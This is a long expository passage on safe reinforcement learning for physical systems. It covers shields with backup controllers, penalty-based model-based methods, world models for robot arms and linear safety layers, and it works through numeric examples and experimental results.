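Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent speeds up or slows down an object on a line and must keep its position and speed within limits. In the second, the agent controls a pendulum with limits on its angle and speed. In the third, it steers a vehicle that travels at constant speed and must avoid a rectangular obstacle.

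| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a line, $L=1.73$ (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Same, $L=1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| Same, $L=2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| Same, $L=1.73$, only one pair known exactly at the start | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, $L=3$ | 14 | 52% |
| Same, $L=4$ | 1 | 9% |
| Same, $L=3$, wider sets in the prior model | 6 | 10% |
| Vehicle, $L=3$ | 10 | 96% |

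There were no violations, but this follows from the proof, because the prior models were sets drawn around the true successors and so were calibrated by construction. The experiments are more informative about how far the zone grows. For the object on a line, raising $L$ to 16% above its true value cut the share found from 100% to about 1%. For the pendulum, the missing half may be impossible to explore safely, or the simplified pruning may have left too many successors in the model. Yang and colleagues do not determine which.

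For a real machine, they suggest building the prior model from physical equations, with a range for each unknown quantity such as mass or friction. Where no equations exist, a statistical model fitted to earlier data could supply the sets, but these would contain the true successor only with high probability. Even if a set misses the true successor, the agent stays safe as long as the worst successor in each set is at least as dangerous as the true one.

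The constant $L$ is harder to get right. One can estimate it from the steepest changes in recorded data. Yang and colleagues also suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, but warn that it must not fall below the true value. This is risky on a real system, because a growing zone looks like progress even when $L$ is too low. In the boat example, the value of $L$ that made the zone grow fastest also took the boat over the weir.

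### Gaussian processes and the cost of a grid

Earlier methods for the same problem mostly use Gaussian processes, the statistical models that Turchetta and colleagues used for the rover. These models have a built-in assumption of continuity, with margins of error that widen away from the data, and they usually need few measurements.

Yang and colleagues single out a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues. It combines a Gaussian process model of the dynamics with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the function falls from every state below a certain level, a system that starts below that level stays there. At first the model's margins of error are wide, so the method can confirm this only for a small region. Data from that region narrow the margins, and the region grows. Yang and colleagues object that such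 methods enlarge the safe region in practice without establishing how large it could become.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the safe region more directly, by determining for each state whether the best possible control can keep the system away from failure despite any disturbance. This is the continuous counterpart of the shield's backward calculation. In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues combined reachability analysis with a Gaussian process model. In their method, a safe controller takes over when the agent is about to leave the safe region, and the computed region becomes less conservative as the model improves.

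This calculation is usually done on a grid that covers the whole state space, so the computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 points for its angle and speed. A cart balancing a pole has four dimensions and needs 100 million. A six-dimensional system needs a trillion points, which would take up eight terabytes at eight bytes each, and an 11-dimensional system needs $10^{22}$ points.

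### A backup controller instead of a grid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids the grid by checking only what the system could do next. The designer supplies a simple backup controller that pushes the system back towards a resting state, and an invariant set, which is a region around that state that the system never leaves under this controller.

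When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates that action followed by, by default, 20 steps under the backup controller. It permits the action if the simulated system avoids failure throughout and ends in the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup controller can bring the system back safely within those steps.

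The simulation runs in a Gaussian process model learned from the agent's data. After each simulated step, the shield approximates the possible states by a normal distribution and uses that distribution as the input to the next step. The likely states form an ellipsoid, which must stay clear of the failure states at every step and fit inside the invariant set at the end. The agent also practises its task in short rollouts inside the model without the shield, since failures there do no damage.

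Goodall allows a risk of one in ten thousand per step. Over a run of 200 steps, these risks can add up to 2%, so the theoretical guarantee is a 98% chance of no violation. Confirming such a small risk at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 random simulations for each action. The direct calculation needs only one pass. In a timing test on the cart and pole with 20 recovery steps, it took 1.7 seconds, while even 5,000 random simulations took 36 seconds.

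By the end of training, the shielded agent committed no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that limits only the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, had a safety probability between 90% and 100%. Safety sometimes reduced reward. In one task with an obstacle, the shielded agent's return was 22.9, while an agent that committed a violation in every run got 34.2.

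But the agent's first data come from random actions, and the shield's margins of error are unreliable until the model has enough data. Goodall acknowledges temporary violations early in training but gives no total. The guarantee takes effect only once the model is calibrated, so it does not cover the period when the agent collects the data that first make the model usable.

The backup controllers and most of the invariant sets also came from the simulators' own equations, even though the agent had to learn its dynamics model. An engineer with a new machine would need to know it well enough to design these parts. The proof also assumes that the simulated states closely follow a normal distribution. Statistical tests mostly supported this for the cart and pole. In the obstacle tasks, the distribution failed a test for symmetry at every step from 12 to 20, so the guarantee is only approximate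 there.

The method depends heavily on the backup controller. In a test on a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state dimensions, the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode every action. The robot scored 1,000 points for staying upright for all 1,000 steps, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall describes finding large enough invariant sets for such systems as an open problem, and expects the Gaussian processes to require a lot of computation above about 20 dimensions.

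### Learning the backup policy as well

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for the designer to supply a backup controller. The agent simultaneously learns a task policy and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever failing. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

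RECREG has three versions for small environments, none of which uses Gaussian processes. In the first, the designer supplies the exact transition probabilities. In the second, the agent estimates them by counting how often each next state occurs. In the third, it learns the risk directly, without a dynamics model. The last two need neither prior data nor a backup controller.

However, the guarantee for the counting version applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. One test environment is a slippery grid of 400 squares, some of them lava. With the settings used in the experiments, the formula in the proof requires about 38 billion tries of each action in each square. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would be enough on a grid where each move has only a few possible results, but the agent would still have to try stepping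 into the lava.

The three versions performed very differently in a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, one ghost and one piece of food worth one point. The required safety probability was 99%.

| Version | Runs without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities supplied | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated by counting | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Risk learned without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

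These figures are from late in training. The counting version came close to the required level but hardly ever reached the food. The version without a model usually got the food, but the ghost caught Pac-Man in about one run in ten. In simpler environments, both usually met the requirement. In a media-streaming task that required 96%, for example, they reached 98.5% and 96.1%.

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the table of probabilities with a neural-network world model. When a simulated vehicle had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the shield lowered the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%, and the average return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. In a harder version, the rate fell from 18.8% to 2.1%, and the return from 20.6 to 7.9.

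Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, starts from some initial data and follows the same cycle as safe equilibrium exploration. It uses the disagreement between learned models to judge how far the agent can extrapolate, so the designer does not have to estimate $L$. But because it lacks a reliable limit like $L$, the method makes failures during training much rarer but does not rule them out.

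## Walking robots and robot arms: foreseeing failure in a learned simulator

Grids and Gaussian processes become impractical for systems with many dimensions, such as walking robots. A neural network can learn the dynamics of these robots from recorded transitions, and an agent can then use the network as a simulator to practise in, where falls do no damage. But nobody can prove how far the network's predictions are from the truth.

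In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma argue for learning a dynamics model. Engineers often know which states count as failures, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a sudden spike in a patient's blood sugar. A model-free agent typically cannot use this knowledge in advance, so it has to enter some failure states before it learns to avoid them. An agent with a dynamics model can predict that an action will lead to a failure it has never experienced. If the engineer later adds another failure state, the agent can use the same model to find the actions that lead to it.

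### Looking far enough ahead to stop

Thomas and colleagues illustrate their idea with a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, so its state is already unrecoverable. To avoid such states, the agent only has to look ahead by the time it takes to stop. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about one second from 25 km/h and in four seconds from 100 km/h. If the agent makes ten decisions per second, it has to look 10 or 40 steps ahead.

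The designer labels only the failure states, because labelling the unrecoverable states would require knowledge of the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues instead assume that there is a number $H$ such that, from any unrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to a failure within $H$ steps. An agent that can predict $H$ steps correctly can then identify unrecoverable states without labels.

### How large the penalty has to be

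The method treats a failure state as permanent and changes the reward there to a penalty of $C$ at every step. $C$ must be large enough that the agent prefers every safe action to every unsafe one.

Suppose the system is deterministic and the ordinary reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties begin. With discounting, these rewards add up to $(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the endless penalties afterwards take away $\gamma^H C/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is the most that an unsafe action can return:

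$$\frac{r_{\max}-\gamma^H\,(r_{\max}+C)}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever and earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The first quantity is smaller than the second if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. With these values, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 100.

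| Steps until failure, $H$ | Most the agent can earn first | Penalty $C$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 151 |

A slow failure needs a much larger penalty because the agent collects more reward before it happens and because discounting shrinks distant penalties. If the designer assumes that failure takes ten steps but it takes a hundred, a penalty of 0.11 leaves an unsafe action with a return of up to 59, and the agent would prefer it to a safe action with a return of 50.

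Geibel and Wysotzki objected to penalties because an operator who sets one still cannot tell how likely an accident is. The formula resolves this problem for deterministic systems, where the best policy under a large enough penalty never causes a failure if it starts in a safe state. In a random system, even the most careful action may carry some risk, so raising the penalty lowers that action's value too. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics but leave experiments for later work.

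### Planning for the worst successor

The agent does not know the true dynamics, so the theory gives it an uncertain model $\hat f$, as in the boat example. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat f(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. As in the calculation of $G$ for the boat, the worst successor in the set always occurs and the agent then acts as well as possible.

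If the model is calibrated, meaning that every set contains the true successor, the worst-case value never exceeds the true value. With a sufficient penalty, the true value of an unsafe action is below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so any action whose worst-case value reaches that level must be safe. The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value, so it chooses a safe action whenever at least one action reaches that level.

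Far from the recorded data, a set must be large to guarantee that it contains the true successor. The worst case is then so bad that perhaps no action reaches the required level. If none does, the theorem does not specify what to do.

### From the theorem to four simulated robots

The working algorithm, SMBPO, differs from the theory in several ways. It trains a handful of neural networks on all the transitions recorded so far, and each network predicts a normal distribution over next states. Their predictions differ somewhat because the networks start from different random values. The algorithm treats these predictions as the possible successors, with no guarantee that the true successor is among them.

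SMBPO also averages over the networks instead of taking the worst case. Suppose five networks each predict a different next state for a walking robot. In four of them, the robot stays upright and the value is 60. In the fifth, it can no longer avoid a fall and the value is −5. With rewards between 0 and 1, the required level is 0, so taking the worst case would rule out the action because −5 is too low. The average is 47, so the agent may well choose the action. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration.

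The agent first gathers data with random actions. It then repeatedly acts in the environment, retrains the networks and improves its policy with rollouts in the learned simulator. Each rollout begins in a recorded state and lasts ten steps. About 90% of the examples used to improve the policy come from these rollouts. SMBPO has no shield, so the agent can still carry out an action whose outcome the networks predicted wrongly.

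The test robots were a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Falling counted as a violation for the hopper, ant and humanoid, as did touching the ground with its head for the cheetah. The robots received a reward for moving forward. The standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks also give a bonus for staying upright, but Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the reward did not already include the safety rule.

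The experiments compared SMBPO with four model-free methods, including Recovery RL and one that uses safety Q-functions, with five runs of each method. SMBPO reached similar or better returns with far fewer violations, though it did not eliminate them. Without the penalty, it learned about as efficiently but had more violations. Raising the penalty further made violations rarer but slowed learning. The method's drawback is computing time, since a single run could take 72 hours on one graphics processor.

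### A short view or an unreliable one

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so errors compound. If a model overestimates the factor by which a robot's tilt grows at each step by 1%, the predicted tilt is about 10% too large after 10 steps, 2.7 times the true value after 100 steps, and 145 times after 500. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that a model with a one-step error of only 1% can diverge greatly from reality.

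Prediction errors can also die out, as in a pendulum slowed by friction. But a robot about to fall is unstable, so small differences in its state grow quickly, and predictions can become unreliable when the agent most needs them to avoid the fall.

A longer horizon lets an agent foresee hazards earlier, but it also lets errors in the model accumulate. An agent that makes ten decisions per second and looks ten steps ahead can protect a car at 25 km/h but not one at 100 km/h, which needs 40 steps. Over 40 steps, a 1% error in a quantity's growth per step compounds to nearly 50%. The longer horizon also requires a larger penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that draws on 163 works, that neither a short horizon nor a large penalty is always safer. A short horizon can miss delayed hazards, and too much caution can prevent the agent from collecting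 the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

One response is to divide a long task into parts. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy sets intermediate goals in regions that seem safe, and a second uses rollouts in a learned model to reach each goal safely. The method stayed within its safety budget in long navigation and manipulation tasks, but it still depends on the first policy to choose goals that do not lead towards a distant hazard.

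### Robot arms that train inside a video

The hopper's state is a short list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. A robot arm that clears a table using a camera has no such list, because the scene may contain objects that nobody described in advance. Researchers therefore use a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations, or a compressed form of them, from past observations and actions.

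*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The tasks include putting a bowl on a plate without touching a nearby obstacle. The world model is an adapted video generator with 14 billion parameters. For each group of four related tasks, it learned from 1,500 trajectories recorded in a conventional simulator, and half of those trajectories contained a collision.

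Training the policy takes place entirely inside the predicted video:

- From one starting image and instruction, the policy produces 16 different attempts at the task.
- For each block of eight motor commands, the world model predicts eight video frames. The predicted scene is the starting point for the next block. An attempt of 240 steps thus takes 30 rounds of prediction.
- A success classifier looks at the predicted frames and estimates whether the robot has completed the task.
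- A separate network, the contact head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
- The training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

*SafeDojo* separates the reward for success from the cost of contact because a robot may finish a task after knocking over a glass, or avoid every collision by standing still. The reward is the average success score over all steps, and the cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities. If an arm touches an obstacle for 16 steps out of 240, this cost is 1, while an average over the whole attempt would be 0.07, well below the limit of 0.2.

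The algorithm then measures how far each attempt lies above or below the average of its group, in reward and in cost, and combines the two:

$$A=A^{\text{reward}}-\eta A^{\text{cost}}.$$

The weight $\eta$ changes by $0.05(\bar c-0.2)$, so it rises when the group's average cost $\bar c$ is above the limit of 0.2 and falls when it is below. For example, an attempt might be one standard deviation above average in reward and 1.5 above average in cost. With $\eta=0.2$, its combined score is $1-0.2\times1.5=+0.7$, so training makes this dangerous attempt more likely. Raising $\eta$ to 1 lowers the score to $1-1\times1.5=-0.5$, and training then makes the attempt less likely.

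The adjustment is slow. With an average cost of 0.6, moving $\eta$ from 0.2 to 1 takes 40 updates, and the whole training has only 20 to 100. The starting value therefore still matters, even though the automatic adjustment is meant to spare the designer from choosing a fixed weight. On one test task, 38%, 58% and 26% of attempts succeeded without a collision for starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

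### More finished tasks, nearly as many collisions

The table shows results for 16 simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target. All the methods start from the same policy. AEGIS adds a filter that corrects actions using the geometry of the scene, SafeVLA trains with a safety cost but without a world model, and WMPO trains in a world model without a safety cost. The last column is the average of the per-task results.

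| Method | Task completed | Completed without collision | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success, 8.25 percentage points above SafeVLA. But it collided almost as often as SafeVLA, so most of its advantage came from completing more tasks. AEGIS had the fewest collisions and completed the fewest tasks. When the obstacles were in new places along the arm's path, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had nearly the same rate of safe success (49.6% and 49.5%), and SafeDojo collided slightly more often.

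The difference was larger on physical robot arms. In 50 trials across five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38, 35 of them without contact, while SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. These figures are rough because each task had only ten trials.

The contact head needed examples of collisions, all of which came from simulation. For the physical robots, *SafeDojo* added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones. It used 750 simulated collision trajectories per group of tasks, far fewer than the 4,282 unsafe trajectories that SafeVLA produced while training on one group. The learned simulator thus reduces the need for unsafe experience, but it depends on a conventional simulator in which the robot can collide.

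The contact head uses the scene at the start of each block and the eight proposed commands, but not the video predicted for that block. In a test on one task, adding the predicted scenes raised safe success only from 48% to 50% and slightly lowered task success. Using predicted scenes without the proposed commands gave 36% safe success. Video prediction lets the policy practise whole tasks, but most of the information about imminent contact is already in the present scene and the proposed commands.

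### When the prediction is plausible but wrong

Suppose a gripper closes too loosely and the bowl slips out, but the predicted video shows the bowl arriving on the plate. The success classifier then gives a high score, and training reinforces the loose grip. The contact head also evaluates the next movements from a false scene. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes this as a world model's errors becoming false learning signals. Its method scores the reliability of each imagined trajectory and uses that score when updating the policy.

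World models are prone to this mistake because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimism bias" for predicting success when an action should fail. It alters successful movements in six ways, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, and checks whether the predicted video shows the failure. The bias was widespread across 12 model configurations. Realistic-looking video was a poor guide to whether a model followed the commanded action, and larger models were not reliably better.

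Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, carried out such altered movements to confirm that they actually failed. They then tested a published model that predicts how likely a robot is to succeed. Even after further training on the official data, it rated 80% of 484 failing sequences as successes, but only 69% of the successful ones, so its predictions were no better than chance. The same network completed over 96% of the tasks when it controlled the robot, which shows that a policy can be very good at a task and still be unable to predict failure.

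Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the official data and recordings of altered movements, some of which failed and some of which still succeeded. Across four training runs, the retrained model rated 30% to 43% of the failures as successes. In tests on a physical arm with a video-predicting model, the share of failures rated as successes fell from 90% to 33%. Ordinary failures by the robot's own policy helped much less than failures made by altering a successful movement, even when the number of failures was the same.

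A less optimistic model can still be unusable if it mistakes too many successes for failures. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but more than 99% of successes as failures, so a shield that relied on it would block almost everything. Even in the main test, the repair raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 38%.

The bias also matters when engineers use a world model to test a policy before deployment. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps, mostly for policies with low success rates. Its training method reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *WorldFailBench* (2026) adds that a model must reproduce the conditions under which a policy starts to fail, because otherwise engineers may think the policy is reliable in conditions where it isn't.

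### Comparing predictions with what happened

Disagreement between several networks is a common warning sign, but the networks can all make the same error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car over normal ground, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. There, an obstacle that the model placed nine steps away was only six steps away. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and safety filters from earlier work let the car collide.

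Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera image. If recent predictions were far off, their filter widens the range of possible states around the next prediction and rates the action by the worst of them. In the slippery area, the measured error rose and the filter steered the car away in time. The method also reduced failures in tests with robot hardware.

The same comparison would help with the turbine and its wrong humming factor of 1.9. At full fuel and minimum humming, the model would predict 0.343 after one step but the sensor would measure 0.361, and the turbine could still recover at that point. But the warning always comes after the first wrong prediction, so it doesn't help if that first mistake is fatal. Cao and Bansal's proven guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers, but it does not directly limit collisions.

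### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner makes model errors more dangerous because it searches for plans the model rates highly. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 are safe, and the model misclassifies 2% of the unsafe ones as safe. The model then approves about 20 unsafe plans and the 10 safe ones, so two thirds of the approved plans are unsafe even though the model classifies 98% of all plans correctly. If the unsafe ones also have higher predicted rewards, the planner will choose one of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore treats compounding error as a problem of decision-making as well as prediction.

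*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) imposes a safety condition on every step of a plan instead of filtering plans afterwards. A network learns the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner limits how quickly that distance may shrink. For many plans, the program can certify that this condition holds throughout, but only in the learned model, not in the real environment. In the main comparison, on two simulated navigation tasks, the planner had fewer violations than methods that sampled 128 times as many plans in the same time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

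### What to measure

Wang and colleagues sort the failures of world models by where the first error occurs. The data may lack a rare hazard, the compressed state may lose an object that is temporarily hidden, or the model may predict the wrong consequence of an action. The model may also make confident predictions where it has little data. Even with perfect predictions, a planner is unsafe if its list of penalties omits a hazard. SafeDojo, for example, learns from labels that record only whether contact occurred, so it cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

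They recommend against judging safety by average prediction error, because a small average can hide a disastrous error just before a collision. Researchers should report accuracy separately for dangerous moments and for different prediction horizons. They should also try different actions from the same starting scene and check that the predicted future changes accordingly, since a realistic video of the one future that happened does not test whether the model responds correctly to other actions.

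For planning, Wang and colleagues propose giving the same list of plans to the world model and to an independent simulator. The test would count how many of the world model's highest-ranked plans are dangerous and measure how much worse its top-ranked plan is than the best safe plan. They present this as a recommendation, since the field has no established test of this kind.

Counting real collisions remains necessary, but it takes many trials. A robot that completes ten trials without a collision could still have a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The count also does not identify what caused each collision. *SafeDojo* reports video quality, contact-head accuracy and the number of collisions, but does not trace individual collisions back to errors in the predicted video, so it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions a better world model would prevent.

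## The safety layer: predicting one safety signal instead of the next state

A cooling unit in a data centre has to keep a few temperatures and pressures below their limits. To check an action against those limits, a controller only needs to predict how much the action will change those readings, not everything else that will happen in the building. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built a method on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They call such a reading a safety signal. Other examples are the torque in a robot's joint and the distance from a car to an obstacle.

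The goal was to have no safety violations, even during training. If the agent had only a short list of possible actions, a classifier trained on old records could rule out the unsafe ones. But the settings of a cooling unit vary continuously, so the agent needs a way to find a safe action close to the one it chose.

### A linear model of each signal

Let $c(s)$ be the present value of a safety signal. The model predicts its value after action $a$ as

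$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The sensitivity $g(s)$ is the change in the signal per unit of action, with one number for each component of the action. A small neural network computes it from the current state, so the effect of an action can vary from state to state. Within any one state, doubling the action doubles the effect.

The network learns from single recorded transitions by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and measured signal. It doesn't matter who or what chose the recorded actions. Dalal and colleagues consider this a key advantage, because people or complicated software usually run such plants, and nobody can write down the exact rule they followed.

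The formula has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action. If the action is zero, the model predicts that the signal will stay the same. This works for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but not for a spaceship that keeps drifting with its engines off.

### The smallest correction

The safety layer sits between the agent's policy and the machine. If the predicted signal exceeds the limit $C$, the layer replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the prediction within the limit. For a single limit, the answer is

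$$a^* = a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.8 and the limit is 1. The agent proposes to turn the cooling down by 1 unit, and the sensitivity is 0.5. The predicted temperature is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. So $\lambda$ is 0.3/0.5² = 1.2, and the corrected action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This lowers the predicted temperature to 1.

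With two controls, the layer mainly adjusts the one that has the larger effect on the safety signal. If the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.1 and the agent proposes 1 for both controls, the corrected values are about 0.23 and 0.85.

The correction takes three lines of code. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible neural network that took both the state and the action as inputs. Correcting actions with it required a numerical search at every step, which was slow and unstable and needed careful tuning.

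The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the sensitivity. If the true value is 0.75, the "safe" action of 0.4 raises the temperature to 1.1. Operators can guard against such errors by setting a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.9, the layer would cut the action to 0.2, and the temperature would rise to only 0.95.

### A smaller model, but still a model

The safety layer predicts an action's effect on one safety signal instead of predicting the whole next state. It never builds one prediction on another, so errors cannot compound. But $g(s)$ is still in effect a dynamics model of that signal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) names the need for a model, given or learned, as the method's drawback. Zhao and colleagues list the safety layer among the methods that are safe during training, assuming the cost is linear.

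The designer must also know which quantities matter and be able to measure them.

### Tests with balls and spaceships

The experiments used four simulated tasks rather than a cooling unit. In two of them, the agent set a ball's velocity to move it towards a changing target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a fixed target with thrust engines, through a corridor or across a diamond-shaped arena. Leaving the permitted region or touching a wall was a violation and ended the episode.

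For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and used them to train networks with just ten hidden units. They then trained the agent with the safety layer, which kept a margin from the boundaries of 0.1 units for the ball and 0.05 units for the spaceship. The ball's region and the corridor were both 1 unit wide.

With the layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten training runs on any task. Without it, a large share of episodes ended in violations, even when the agent was penalized for going near a boundary. Six penalty zones were tested, and none fixed this. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting the walls before they found it.

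The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes at the start, which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues expect a conservative backup controller to take over on a real plant at a stricter limit, before any damage occurs.

They also found that varied actions in the recorded episodes mattered more to the safety layer than low prediction error. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well.

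*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports much worse results with the same method. The table shows the share of steps with a violation after training.

| Task | No safety method | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Drone following a path | 48.4% | 18.8% |
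| Moving around hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and the fact that the layer looks only one step ahead. Their test was also harder than the original one because it used a signal that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They chose this signal to avoid designing one for each task. Unlike the distance to an obstacle, which shrinks gradually as a car approaches, a collision signal stays at 0 until the car hits the obstacle. The results therefore show how much the method depends on a signal that changes smoothly before a violation.

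### Every step permitted, and still a collision

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have long-term effects. They argue that in the physical systems they consider, correcting one or a few actions is enough, as long as the limits leave some slack for inertia.

A cart heading for a wall shows what can happen without enough slack. It starts at rest 20 metres from the wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. At each step, the agent can change the cart's speed by up to 1 metre per step, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The agent always proposes full acceleration. In this example, the safety layer predicts the next distance perfectly, including the drift that the linear formula leaves out.

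| Step | Change in speed | New speed | Distance to the wall | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | −1 (corrected) | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | −1 (full braking) | 3 | Collision | |

The layer permits the fifth step because the cart will still be 5 metres from the wall afterwards. But the cart then needs 10 metres to stop, so it is in an unrecoverable state. At the sixth step, the layer changes full acceleration to full braking, which meets the 1-metre limit exactly. At the seventh step, no available action meets the limit.

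A wider margin would prevent the collision. If the cart's top speed is 5, the layer has to start braking at 11 metres from the wall. If the top speed is 10, it has to start at 46 metres, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. With a margin that wide, the cart could never park close to the wall, even if it approached slowly.

### Several limits at once

The short formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at any moment. Suppose a ball is heading into a corner, and the signals for both walls are at 0.8 with a limit of 1. Each signal depends only on the speed toward its own wall, with a sensitivity of 0.5, and the agent proposes a speed of 1 toward each wall. The formula corrects for only one wall, reducing that speed to 0.4 and leaving the other at 1, so the predicted signal for the second wall is still 1.3.

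Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest treating the smaller of two distances as a single signal, or trying every combination of limits if only a few can matter at once.

*CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for four-rotor drones, handles five linear limits on three control inputs together. When no action satisfies all five, the drone carries out the policy's original action, restricted only by what the motors can do. A rule like this would make the cart accelerate into the wall at the seventh step, even though braking would soften the impact.

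### Longer forecasts for real cooling plants

A team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, including one of Dalal's co-authors, later ran live trials of reinforcement learning on cooling plants at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings.

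Their method still predicts only what matters for safety, but it drops the linear formula and predicts further ahead. For each of 24 limits, neural networks predict the highest or lowest value that the relevant reading will reach over a set period. The program samples 100,000 possible actions and discards those likely to break a limit, allowing for disagreement between the networks. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tries another in order to learn.

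The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's own controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits, and small violations were acceptable in these buildings. The building management system also ran its own safety checks on every action.

Where engineers know the physics, they can use it instead of a learned model. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes safety layers for data-centre cooling that are based on thermodynamic models.

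### A linear limit that accounts for the future

A different limit at the fifth step would have kept the cart safe. At a speed of 4 and a distance of 10 metres, it has to slow down by at least 0.25. Full braking after that stops it exactly 1 metre from the wall. The condition $a\le-0.25$ is still a single linear limit on the action, so the layer can apply the same short correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) defines safe actions this way, taking all later steps into account.

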